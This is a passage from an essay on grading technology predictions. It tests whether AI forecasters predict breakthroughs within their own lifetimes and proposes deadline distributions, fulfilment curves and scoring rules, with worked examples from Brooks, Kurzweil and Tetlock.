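*r* = −*s*<sub>a</sub> / √(*s*<sub>a</sub>² + *s*<sub>e</sub>²)

If predictions followed the predictor's lifespan without error, the correlation between age and horizon would be −1, because each additional year of age would take one year off the horizon. If the errors varied as much as the ages, the correlation would be −0.71, and if they varied three times as much, it would be −0.32. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in its edited version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala had used. For a correlation that small, the errors would have to vary about 59 times as much as the ages. If the ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, the errors would have one of about 700 years, which is too large for the predictions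 to be described as following the predictor's lifespan.

However, the collection contains only 65 predictions. Even if AI Impacts knew the age of the person behind each one, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. That range is wide enough to include a weak version of the pattern, in which the errors vary nearly four times as much as the ages. A few very distant dates can also hide a correlation. AI Impacts acknowledges that some other effect may be masking the law, as could happen if older researchers had become more cautious after earlier disappointments.

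A correlation near zero is also consistent with the weak form as Kelly worded it. If horizons are short and unrelated to age, most predictions will still fall within the predictors' lifetimes. But such a correlation removes the reason for calling the pattern a law about lifetimes, because any group of fairly young people making fairly short-range forecasts would produce it.

### Evidence from surveys

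Surveys reach more people than a search for public statements does, including people who would never have volunteered a prediction. None of the large surveys of AI researchers tests the law directly, but two compare forecasts with a proxy for age.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. For 289 respondents, they then checked which personal characteristics predicted how many years away the respondent placed a 50 per cent chance of such AI. They used years since first degree as a stand-in for age. Respondents who had earned their degrees earlier gave slightly shorter timelines, as the law would predict, but the estimated effect was only about as large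 as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The same analysis included a test that AI Impacts had recommended. If wishful thinking affects the dates people predict, those who expect AI to be good for humanity should also expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with an estimated effect about a quarter the size of its standard error. This is better evidence against wishful thinking than the age result, because people can hope for AI for reasons other than preventing their own death.

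Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a larger survey in October 2023 and found no significant relationship between forecasts and how long respondents had worked in their field (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). That comparison covered only 208 of the 2,778 participants, and time in a field indicates age less reliably than the date of a degree, since people change fields.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. On average, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 24 years ahead. Those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability at 10, 20 and 50 years gave answers that implied 34 years. A 55-year-old who can expect to live to 80 has 25 years left, so the typical forecast would fall within that person's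 lifetime under the first wording but not under the second. Anyone who tests the law on answers from different surveys could attribute a difference to hope when the wording caused it.

The forecasts also changed faster than respondents' life expectancy could. The average date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the conferences they added in 2023, so the change in the sample probably doesn't explain the shift. News about AI is a far more likely cause.

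The general public might be more inclined to hope than researchers are. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedish adults. Of these, 82.6 per cent expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 28.4 per cent expected machines that could do every kind of job as well as people, and most of those thought this was more than twenty years away. The technology most likely to prolong the respondents' lives therefore got the nearest date, as Garreau's suggestion implies. But medical breakthroughs are also much easier to achieve than machines that can do every job, so we don't need hope to explain the order.

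The Swedish survey can't show whether older people gave earlier dates for human-level machines. Its latest option was "more than 20 years", which probably means after death for a 75-year-old but could mean middle age for a 25-year-old. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to whether people were optimistic, sceptical or ambivalent about AI, but they did not use the question about human-level machines to form these groups. A direct test would need each person's year of birth and the exact date they predict, ideally for both a welcome and an unwelcome event.

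### Always twenty years away

A rival explanation is that people, whatever their age, may like to say that AI is about twenty years off whenever they are asked. *AI timeline predictions* gives the usual cynical reason, which is that a breakthrough two decades away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough off for the predictor to have retired before anyone can check.

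The 2012 data fit this pattern better than they fit the Maes–Garreau law. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Excluding dates more than 75 years away, 40 per cent of the rest lie 15 to 25 years ahead and half lie 15 to 30 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar cluster, so people had long been predicting that AI was about twenty years away.

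A cluster like this would make the weak form look true, because anyone under 55 who can expect to live to 80 and predicts AI in 15 to 25 years has placed it within their own lifetime. But the strong form would be true only for people in their late fifties or sixties, which may be why Armstrong thought he saw a very weak effect among fifty-year-olds.

Armstrong's midpoint rule could have created part of the cluster, because it halves the horizon of any "within" phrase he read as a range. The table shows the effect on some round numbers.

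| Phrase | Horizon if it is an end date | Horizon if it is a range |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 20 years" | 20 | 10 |
| "Within 25 years" | 25 | 12 |
| "Within 30 years" | 30 | 15 |
| "Within 40 years" | 40 | 20 |
| "Within 50 years" | 50 | 25 |

Using midpoints moves the last three phrases into the cluster of 15 to 25 years but moves the first two out of it. The net effect depends on which phrases people used most. "Within thirty years" has a midpoint of exactly 15, so it falls inside the "15 to 25 years" that the paper's abstract describes but outside the 16-to-25-year range that the paper counts.

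Fortunately, Armstrong later made a new chart from AI Impacts' version of the data. It uses the minimum probable years, so a "within" phrase keeps its end date. AI Impacts published his results:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
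| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is still there without midpoints, but it is flatter. In the original data, 36 per cent of the predictions fell within a ten-year range, while in the new chart the same share covers about fifteen years. Some of the difference may come from AI Impacts' changes to the collection. People probably do favour dates about two decades ahead, but the midpoint rule probably made their predictions look more concentrated than they are.

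Armstrong made the new chart because AI Impacts had found a mistake in the 2012 paper's comparison of experts with non-experts. The public spreadsheet has no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The paper apparently used a column for how the person arrived at the prediction, and treated the entry "expert authority" as meaning "expert". That entry appears 62 times, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 match the number of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

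As a result, several people were in both groups. Brooks and Kurzweil each counted as an expert for one prediction and as a non-expert for another, depending on whether they had given reasons. The paper's finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions therefore has no support. AI Impacts thinks the groups in the new chart look fairly different, although some are very small. The mistake doesn't affect the cluster in the data as a whole or the tests of the Maes–Garreau law, because neither depends on who was classed as an expert.

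More recent surveys show that AI has not always been twenty years away. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put it 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 years ahead in 2022 and 24 years ahead in 2023. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, again 24 years ahead. The last two figures fall inside the old cluster, but the first two are far outside it. If forecasters were answering out of a fixed habit, the horizon would have stayed at about twenty years.

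### A lifetime as a deadline

Age predicts people's dates so poorly that a grader shouldn't use it to set a deadline the predictor never gave. Doing so would also spoil any later test of the law. If a grader sets the deadline for every undated hopeful prediction at the end of the predictor's life, a collection that includes these dates will appear to confirm that people expect the breakthroughs they hope for within their lifetimes.

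A predictor who says "in my lifetime" has set a limit, and the grader only has to convert it to a date. The literal deadline is the day the predictor dies, but then an early death would make "we will have thinking machines in my lifetime" a failure and "we will not have them in my lifetime" a success, even though nothing about machines had changed. The grader also couldn't publish the deadline until the predictor had died.

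Someone who says "uploading will arrive in my lifetime" may also expect medicine to keep them alive until it does. The Technium mentions this hope, which Kelly shares. For such a person, every medical advance moves the deadline further away, so a grader who accepts that person's own estimate of their lifespan may never be able to mark the claim wrong.

A grader can set a date by assuming a lifespan, but the result depends heavily on the lifespan chosen. Brooks was born in the last days of 1954 and published his predictions on 1 January 2018. The table shows how a grader in December 2026 would treat his phrase "not in my lifetime" if the event had not happened by then.

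| Assumed lifespan | Deadline | Horizon from January 2018 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | End of 2024 | 7 years | Correct |
| 80 years | End of 2034 | 17 years | Unresolved |
| 100 years | End of 2054 | 37 years | Unresolved |

The lifespan of 70 that Maes used for her colleagues gives an absurd result here. Brooks's "not in my lifetime" predictions would have counted as correct by the end of 2024, but he was still updating his predictions in 2026. The three deadlines span thirty years, which is longer than the horizon of most of the AI predictions in the 2012 collection. As with "the foreseeable future", a later deadline makes an "in my lifetime" prediction more likely to come true and a "not in my lifetime" prediction less likely.

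Where the predictor gave no date, the fairest deadline is probably the life expectancy of a person of that age, sex and country in the year of the prediction. A 63-year-old can expect to live to an older age than a newborn in the same country, having already survived the risks of the first 63 years. Sotala acknowledged that he had not looked up these figures and had used 80 for nearly everyone. His shortcut is good enough for a rough test on dozens of people, but it could easily change the verdict on one person's claim.

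"In our lifetimes" is harder to date because the speaker may be including the audience. A 70-year-old lecturer who says it to 20-year-old students could mean within ten years or within sixty. If the rest of the lecture doesn't make clear which, the safest deadline is the end of the students' lifetimes.

### Brooks's lifetime, fixed in advance

Brooks avoided these problems by setting the date himself. His label means "not until beyond December 31st, 2049" (Brooks, 2019), which assumes that he will live to 95. Because he was predicting that things would not happen, assuming a long lifespan makes his claims harder to satisfy. Had he assumed a lifespan of 80 years, he could have declared them correct fifteen years earlier.

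Brooks also described 31 December 2049 as the last day of the first half of the century. A reader objected that the half-century ends a year later, and Brooks agreed that the objection was "very pedantic". The dispute doesn't affect the grading because he had written out the full date. If he had written only "not in the first half of the century", graders could have disagreed about how to count an invention made in 2050.

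Brooks marks his predictions with colours. Green means that he was accurate, red that he was too pessimistic and blue that he was too optimistic. An event that he had labelled "not in my lifetime" would turn the label red as soon as it happened, but under his original rules a label can turn green only when 2049 is over. Six of the 2018 predictions had this label:

| Prediction labelled "not in my lifetime" | Standing in July 2026 |
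|---|---|
| Flying cars make up 0.1 per cent of US cars | Open |
| Private cars cross a city underground on pallets at over 100 miles an hour | Open |
| A car in an accident uses a programmed answer to the "trolley problem" of whom to save | Open |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or understands humans as a six-year-old does | Open |
| Rockets carry people between places on Earth in about an hour | Open |
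| A Hyperloop, which sends passenger pods through tubes at very low air pressure, runs regularly between two cities | Marked early |

None of the six labels has turned red. In his 2026 update, Brooks explained that he marked the Hyperloop prediction early because the last company developing the system had gone out of business. He is very probably right, but on a strict reading the claim is unresolved, because more than 23 years remained before the deadline and a new company could still try. Marking it early was a bolder decision than marking his prediction about electric cars with five months to go.

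The fixed date also doesn't help us judge the claim about robots, because people could disagree for decades about whether a machine has a "real idea about its own existence". Some would say it has already happened. The trolley-problem claim should be easier to judge if the manufacturer reveals what the car's software did.

The label covers only a small part of Brooks's list. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), eight years into his 32-year project, he judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For five newer predictions, he chose a ten-year window that ends on 1 January 2036, when he will have just turned 81.

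Brooks set the 2050 deadline in advance, so if he dies before then, someone else could finish the reviews without having to decide what counts as his lifetime.

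## Grading across a range of possible deadlines

Clarke's prediction of remote surgery fails with a default horizon of 37 years and passes with one of 41, and nothing in his book shows which is right. A grader can instead use a range of horizons and weight each by how plausible it is as a reading of the claim.

### A distribution in place of a date

The method treats the unstated horizon *H* as an uncertain number and gives it a probability distribution. If the event came *T* years after the prediction, the claim earns

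credit = P(*H* ≥ *T*)

which is the probability that the deadline had not yet passed. The rest, P(*H* < *T*), counts as failure, because on those readings the event came too late. If the event has still not happened after *t* years, the claim has failed with weight P(*H* < *t*) and stays open with weight P(*H* ≥ *t*). A fixed deadline is the special case in which one horizon has all the probability, so the credit can only be 1 or 0.

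For "soon", a lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice. It never gives a negative horizon, and it suits people who disagree by a factor (one says five years, another says twenty) more than by a fixed number of years. It needs a median *m* and a spread factor *s*, and about two thirds of the probability lies between *m*/*s* and *m* × *s*. With a median of ten years and a spread factor of 2, that is the range from 5 to 20 years. The credit is

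P(*H* ≥ *T*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*m*) / ln *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose somebody wrote in 1997 that robots would soon fold laundry, and the first one went on sale in 2024, 27 years later. Then ln 2.7 / ln 2 is 1.43, and the credit is 1 − Φ(1.43), or about 0.08. If no robot had appeared by then, the claim would be 92 per cent failed and 8 per cent open.

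"Eventually" needs some probability on there being no deadline at all. If we call this weight *q*, and write *H*′ for the horizon on the readings that do have a deadline, the credit becomes

P(*H* ≥ *T*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × P(*H*′ ≥ *T*)

The table gives P(*H* ≥ *T*) for three wordings. "Within a generation" gives equal weight to 20, 25 and 30 years. "Eventually" has *q* = 0.5, and *H*′ has a median of 30 years and a spread factor of 2.

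| Years since the claim | "Soon" | "Within a generation" | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 27 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With these numbers, an "eventually" claim can never be graded as more than half failed. Raising *q* to 1 brings back the strict logical verdict of "inconclusive".

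An "eventually" claim that came true after 27 years gets a credit of 0.78. This looks too generous, since 0.50 of it comes from readings with no deadline, on which the claim could not have failed. Adding the full credit to a total would bring back part of the bias that comes from grading open-ended claims only when they come true. A grader can avoid this by scoring only the readings with a deadline. The claim then gets 0.28 out of a possible 0.50 and counts as half a claim in the total.

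The main advantage of spreading the deadline is that small differences in timing have small effects on credit. A year's delay never lowers a "soon" claim's credit by more than about seven points, whereas with a fixed deadline a single day's delay can take it from full credit to none. But a claim that came true after exactly ten years gets only half credit, although many people would call it a plain success. Average credits are therefore lower than pass rates for claims that came true fairly promptly, so comparing one author's average credit with another's pass rate would be a mistake.

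The grader still has to choose the median and the spread. For "soon" and an event after 27 years, the choice has this effect:

| Median | Spread factor 1.5 | Spread factor 2 | Spread factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 15 years | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20 years | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The claim comes out as more failed than fulfilled under all twelve combinations. That result is more robust than the figure of 0.08, which more than doubles if the median rises by five years.

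A grader who dislikes the formula could ask twenty readers for the latest year they would still count as on time for the claim. If three of them allow 27 years or more, the credit is 3/20, or 0.15. Nobody seems to have published grades for a collection of technology predictions using a distribution over deadlines, whether from a formula or from readers, so the medians and spreads above are only illustrations.

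### The fulfilment curve

A second method drops deadlines and measures how long claims take to come true. A *fulfilment curve* shows the share of claims that came true within one year, two years, and so on. Claims that are still open on the grading date make the curve harder to draw, because we know only their minimum waiting time. Statisticians call such claims *censored*. For example, a claim made in 2012 and still open in 2026 has a waiting time of at least 14 years, but it could come true in year 15 or never.

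Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what is still the standard solution. Let *t*<sub>i</sub> be the waiting times at which claims came true, *d*<sub>i</sub> the number that came true at *t*<sub>i</sub>, and *n*<sub>i</sub> the number that were still open and under observation just before it. The share unfulfilled after *t* years is the product

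*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>) × …

over all *t*<sub>i</sub> up to *t*, and the fulfilment curve is *F*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t*). A censored claim counts in *n*<sub>i</sub> for as long as we have followed it and then drops out.

Here are ten invented claims, graded at the end of 2026 and sorted by waiting time:

| Waiting time | Claim made | Outcome | Claims under observation | Share unfulfilled |
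|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1990 | Fulfilled 1994 | 10 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 7 years | 2019 | Open | 9 | 0.900 |
| 9 years | 1975 | Fulfilled 1984 | 8 | 0.900 × 7/8 = 0.788 |
| 14 years | 2012 | Open | 7 | 0.788 |
| 15 years | 2004 | Fulfilled 2019 | 6 | 0.788 × 5/6 = 0.656 |
| 22 years | 1984 | Fulfilled 2006 | 5 | 0.656 × 4/5 = 0.525 |
| 28 years | 1998 | Open | 4 | 0.525 |
| 35 years | 1960 | Fulfilled 1995 | 3 | 0.525 × 2/3 = 0.350 |
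| 46 years | 1980 | Open | 2 | 0.350 |
| 60 years | 1966 | Open | 1 | 0.350 |

Subtracting from 1 gives the share fulfilled, which is 21 per cent by 10 years, 34 per cent by 20 and 65 per cent by 40. Simpler counts of the same ten claims give different answers:

| Method | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the fulfilled claims | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Count every open claim as unfulfilled | 20% | 30% | 50% |
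| Count only claims at least that old | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Fulfilment curve | 21% | 34% | 65% |

Counting only claims that are old enough is also sound and is easier to explain, but it discards information. With a 40-year deadline, it leaves out the claim from 1998, although it is useful to know that the claim has gone 28 years without coming true.

Ten claims are far too few for a precise curve. At 40 years, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 100 per cent. The last step, at 35 years, depends on three claims, and one success among them raises the curve by more than 17 percentage points.

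### What the curve assumes

The calculation assumes that the claims that drop out would have fared like the ones that stay. In survival analysis terms, the waiting time must be independent of the censoring time. A prediction's censoring time is its age on the grading date, so the calculation assumes that claims from 2019 come true at the same pace as claims from 1960. If futurists have become more cautious or technology now moves faster, later claims will come true in less time, and the right-hand part of the curve, which depends on the oldest claims, will be too low for them.

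*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption slightly, requiring independence only among cases that share the same known characteristics. A grader could therefore draw separate curves for, say, medical and space predictions. Separate curves for each decade would be less useful because a curve can't extend past the time its claims have been followed, which is at most seven years for claims made in 2019.

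The assumption also fails if claims leave the collection for reasons connected with their prospects. If an author withdraws a prediction because it has started to look hopeless, and the grader stops following it that day, the calculation will treat it as having average prospects and the curve will be too high. Graders can avoid this by keeping withdrawn claims in the collection until the grading date.

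The method still works when some claims never come true, but the curve levels off below 100 per cent, and a grader can't tell from the level part whether the remaining claims are impossible or merely slow. Medical data have the same limit. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) points out that studies almost always stop after a finite time, so the models researchers fit to them usually leave some probability beyond the last observation. A grader should therefore report the median wait (35 years in the example) rather than the mean, which would require knowing what happens to the claims from 1966 and 1980. There is no median either if the curve never reaches 50 per cent.

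A curve also grades a set of claims and not any single one. It can show that one author's predictions come true faster than another's, but it gives no verdict on the open claim from 1998. The most it provides is a forecast. For a claim like the others that has already been open for 20 years, the chance of coming true within the next 20 is

[*F*(40) − *F*(20)] / [1 − *F*(20)] = (0.65 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.47

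And a fast curve need not mean foresight, since an author can get one by predicting things that were about to happen anyway.

### Conjectures as a test case

Nobody seems to have published a fulfilment curve for technology predictions. The nearest precedent comes from mathematics, where a conjecture is a statement that someone believes is true but that hasn't been proved. Like an undated prediction, a conjecture can stay open for centuries.

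In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that there was about a 50 per cent chance that somebody would solve the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They based the estimate on how long 18 other solved problems had taken, and a reader objected that this left out problems that remained unsolved. The same omission would shorten the estimated wait for the ten invented claims. The five successes waited 17 years on average, but all ten claims waited a total of 240 years, or 48 years per success.

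Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to do better with Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They found exact dates for 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 still open. They compared the waiting times of the settled conjectures with the ages of the open ones, then simulated collections of conjectures to see which waiting-time distributions would produce similar data. They used this method instead of the Kaplan–Meier formula. The simplest distribution that fitted gave each conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, or an average wait of 100 years. Three more complicated distributions fitted about equally well.

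They concluded that the data could not support much more than that, for two reasons that apply equally to predictions. The number of new conjectures had tripled about every 55 years, roughly in line with world population, so a conjecture from 1990 had far more mathematicians working on it than one from 1850. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that were settled within a few years to a few decades, probably because only those that stay open longer become famous. People may well remember technology predictions selectively in the other direction, since they like to quote old ones that came true.

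Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. At a constant 1 per cent a year, that is the chance of a solution within the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook formulated the problem, to 2024, because 1 − e<sup>−0.53</sup> ≈ 0.41. But by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or 11 per cent. They say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise the 11 per cent, so the match with 41 may be a coincidence. The problem was still open in late 2026. That doesn't refute either estimate, but anyone who uses a fulfilment curve to judge an old open claim should calculate the chance given the years it has already gone unfulfilled.

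### Scoring forecasts that are still open

Some forecasters give a probability for each possible date, as people do on Metaculus. A grader can score such a forecast even while the outcome is open. Survival analysts do this with *proper* scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The approach of Jonkers and colleagues is to cut the forecast off at the point where observation stopped, and then to score it on what an observer could have seen by then. Let *f* be the probability density that the forecast gives to each waiting time, and *F*(*c*) the total probability of the event within *c* years. The logarithmic version of the score, in which lower is better, is

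- −ln *f*(*y*), if the event happened after *y* years;
- −ln[1 − *F*(*c*)], if it has not happened after *c* years.

Suppose that two people made forecasts about laundry robots at the end of 2000. Ana gave 4 per cent to each of the next 20 years, 1 per cent to each of the ten after that, and 10 per cent to "later or never". Ben gave 2 per cent to each of the next 40 years and 20 per cent to "later or never". Using whole years in place of a density, their scores are:

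| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First robot in 2010 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| First robot in 2024 | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| No robot yet | 1.97 | 0.73 |

Ana wins if the robot came early, and Ben wins if it came late or has not come. The last row involves no deadline and no guess about the future. Ana had given a wait of more than 26 years a probability of only 14 per cent, while Ben had given it 48 per cent.

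Such rules are easy to get wrong. Jonkers and colleagues note that a score other researchers proposed for censored outcomes in 2020 later turned out not to be proper in general. The same was true of common versions of the Brier score, which squares the gap between probability and outcome. In their own experiments, some methods that used the forecast to fill in the missing outcomes ranked a wrong forecast above the correct one. A grader would make a similar mistake by asking a confident futurist how the open claims are likely to turn out and then using the answer to score the futurist.

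None of this helps with Clarke or Asimov, who gave no probabilities. The lognormal distribution for "soon" should not be scored as the author's forecast, because the distribution over *H* describes when readers would call the claim overdue, not when the author expected the event. Someone who says "soon" might expect the event in three years and still deserve ten before anyone calls the claim wrong. Jonkers and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on kidney injuries in intensive care, and nobody seems to have used a similar method on a collection of old technology predictions.

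### Allowing for lateness

The most common way to soften a deadline is to forgive predictions that come true a little late. Kurzweil's 86 per cent is the best-known score to include such an allowance. Although Diamandis made the figure popular, the count is Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*:

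| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| "Essentially correct" | 12 | 8% |
| Partly correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The arithmetic is right, since 127 out of 147 is 86.4 per cent. The 12 predictions he counted as only a year or two late account for just 8 percentage points of that.

So the allowance can't account for Luu's score of 7 per cent, or 4 correct predictions out of 59. To reach 86 per cent he would have needed 51, so 47 of the 55 he rejected would have had to be right but slightly late. Some of the gap may come from the choice of predictions, because the two men graded different lists. Luu used the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had linked to as the source of the claim, not the 147 predictions from the book.

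Other people who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 gave results between the two. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, 42 per cent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Adding eight percentage points to allow for lateness would raise the first group's true share only to 50 per cent.

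Most of the difference seems to come from how the graders interpreted the predicted events. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. His label "essentially correct" does not always refer to timing. He applied it to a prediction that high-resolution computers would range in size from rings and pins to thin books, and his discussion of that prediction doesn't mention a delay.

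The score also depends on how a grader divides a text into predictions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an earlier self-assessment of the same book had 108 predictions, of which Kurzweil called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. That makes 94 per cent correct, with predictions that came true late accounting for 12 percentage points instead of 8.

Kurzweil's argument for the allowance is better than his critics might expect. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it was human, by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. He writes that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries,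 or that it will never happen, not that he is off by a few years.

If the question is which of the two men understood the technology better, Kurzweil has a point, because four years in thirty is a small error. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029, and it was Kurzweil who attributed the "centuries" to him. It would be odd to allow Kurzweil four extra years while holding Kapor to a claim he had not staked money on.

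We can state a fair allowance in the same terms as a distribution over deadlines. Suppose the grader gives full credit up to the stated horizon *h*, and then reduces it evenly to zero over the next *w* years. For an event that comes during those years,

credit = 1 − (*T* − *h*) / *w*

The grade is P(*H* ≥ *T*), where *T* is the date the predicted event happens and *H* is a deadline equally likely to fall anywhere between *h* and *h* + *w*. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If *w* is ten years and a computer passed in 2033, he would get 0.6. Kapor, who predicted the opposite, would get 0.4, because raising one side's grade must lower the other's by the same amount.

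The range of deadlines also has to end somewhere. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 Kurzweil was predicting this for 2029, so in 15 years the date had slipped 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. A grader who accepts each new delay because it is only a little longer than the last is treating a dated prediction as a claim that something will happen eventually.

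### Tetlock's "off on timing"

Tetlock heard the same excuse from political experts. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he spent almost twenty years asking them to put probabilities on possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or grow stronger. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences the experts used when events proved them wrong. These include bad luck, an outside shock, a close call, and "off on timing", the claim that the forecast was right but the date was wrong.

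Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. The foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs also relied more on the defences after serious mistakes, so Tetlock tested whether partial credit for claimed near misses would close the gap between the two groups. LeCompte reports that it narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but that only implausibly large adjustments removed it. The test covered near misses in general, so we can't tell from it how much timing alone contributed.

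A simplified example shows why the adjustment has to be so large. Suppose hedgehogs get 40 forecasts in 100 right, foxes get 60 right, and every miss earns partial credit *c*. The hedgehogs then score 40 + 60*c* and the foxes 60 + 40*c*. The gap is 20 × (1 − *c*), which disappears only when *c* = 1 and a miss counts as much as a hit. If only the hedgehogs get partial credit for their misses, they catch up at *c* = 1/3.

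The experts wanted something like this one-sided rule. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that they often asked for leniency because their own forecasts had nearly come true, but hardly any asked for the same leniency towards rivals. The excuses also seem to have made it harder for them to learn, since experts who believe that an event is merely late have little reason to revise their beliefs. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs revised their beliefs by only 19 per cent of the amount probability theory required, given the odds they had stated beforehand, while foxes revised theirs by 59 per cent.

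A prediction that is "off on timing" can still come true, as did the prediction of a laundry robot "by 2020". An honest grader reports that the event happened and that it came four years late, and applies whatever allowance they had fixed in advance.

### Arguing about the distribution

A critic could say that grading across a range of deadlines makes the grader's judgement harder to see. If a grader writes "The claim failed because I allowed ten years", anyone can see the assumption and dispute it. A score of 0.08 looks like a measurement, although it depends on a median and a spread that somebody made up, and few readers will trace the score back to those assumptions.

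Using a made-up distribution of deadlines is a real danger when the grader publishes only the score. When the grader also publishes the median, the spread and the weight on "no deadline", I think the criticism that the distribution is made up mostly fails, because a fixed deadline of ten years is also a made-up distribution, which puts all its weight on one date.

 A critic who thinks that "soon" means five years can put in five and recalculate.

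The recalculation matters because a distribution does not make the choice harmless. Suppose two authors each made two "soon" claims, and all four came true:

| Author | Waiting times | Average credit, median 10 years | Average credit, median 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 30 years | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| B | 12 and 14 years | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Author A leads when the median deadline is 10 years, and author B leads when it is 20. Fixed deadlines of 10 and 20 years would produce the same reversal, but with gaps of 50 points instead of 16 and 9. The smaller gaps better reflect how little we can learn about two people from four claims.

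Sometimes the order doesn't depend on the distribution. P(*H* ≥ *T*) never rises as *T* gets longer, so an author can't fall behind a rival under any distribution if each of the author's claims came true sooner than the rival's claim it is paired with. If B's waits had been 12 and 32 years, A would have the shorter wait in both pairs, and B couldn't come out ahead under any reading of "soon". Readers can check for this if the grader publishes the waiting times along with the scores.

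## Early predictions of machine intelligence, regraded

The most famous predictions about artificial intelligence date from between 1951 and 1967, so every deadline in them has passed. We can grade them as of 5 December 2026 under four rules:

- the shortest fair deadline, the earliest that the predictor's words reasonably allow;
- the longest fair deadline, the latest that they reasonably allow;
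- open until fulfilled, which ignores any deadline and waits for the event;
- the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one.

For the last rule, suppose that somebody made a prediction in year *t* with a horizon of *h* years, and the event came in year *y*. The ratio is

*R* = (*y* − *t*) / *h*

A ratio of 1 or less means the event came on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. If the event has not happened by the grading date *g*, we know only that *R* will be more than (*g* − *t*) / *h*, a minimum that rises every year. An undated claim has no *h* and therefore no ratio.

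### What the pioneers said, and when

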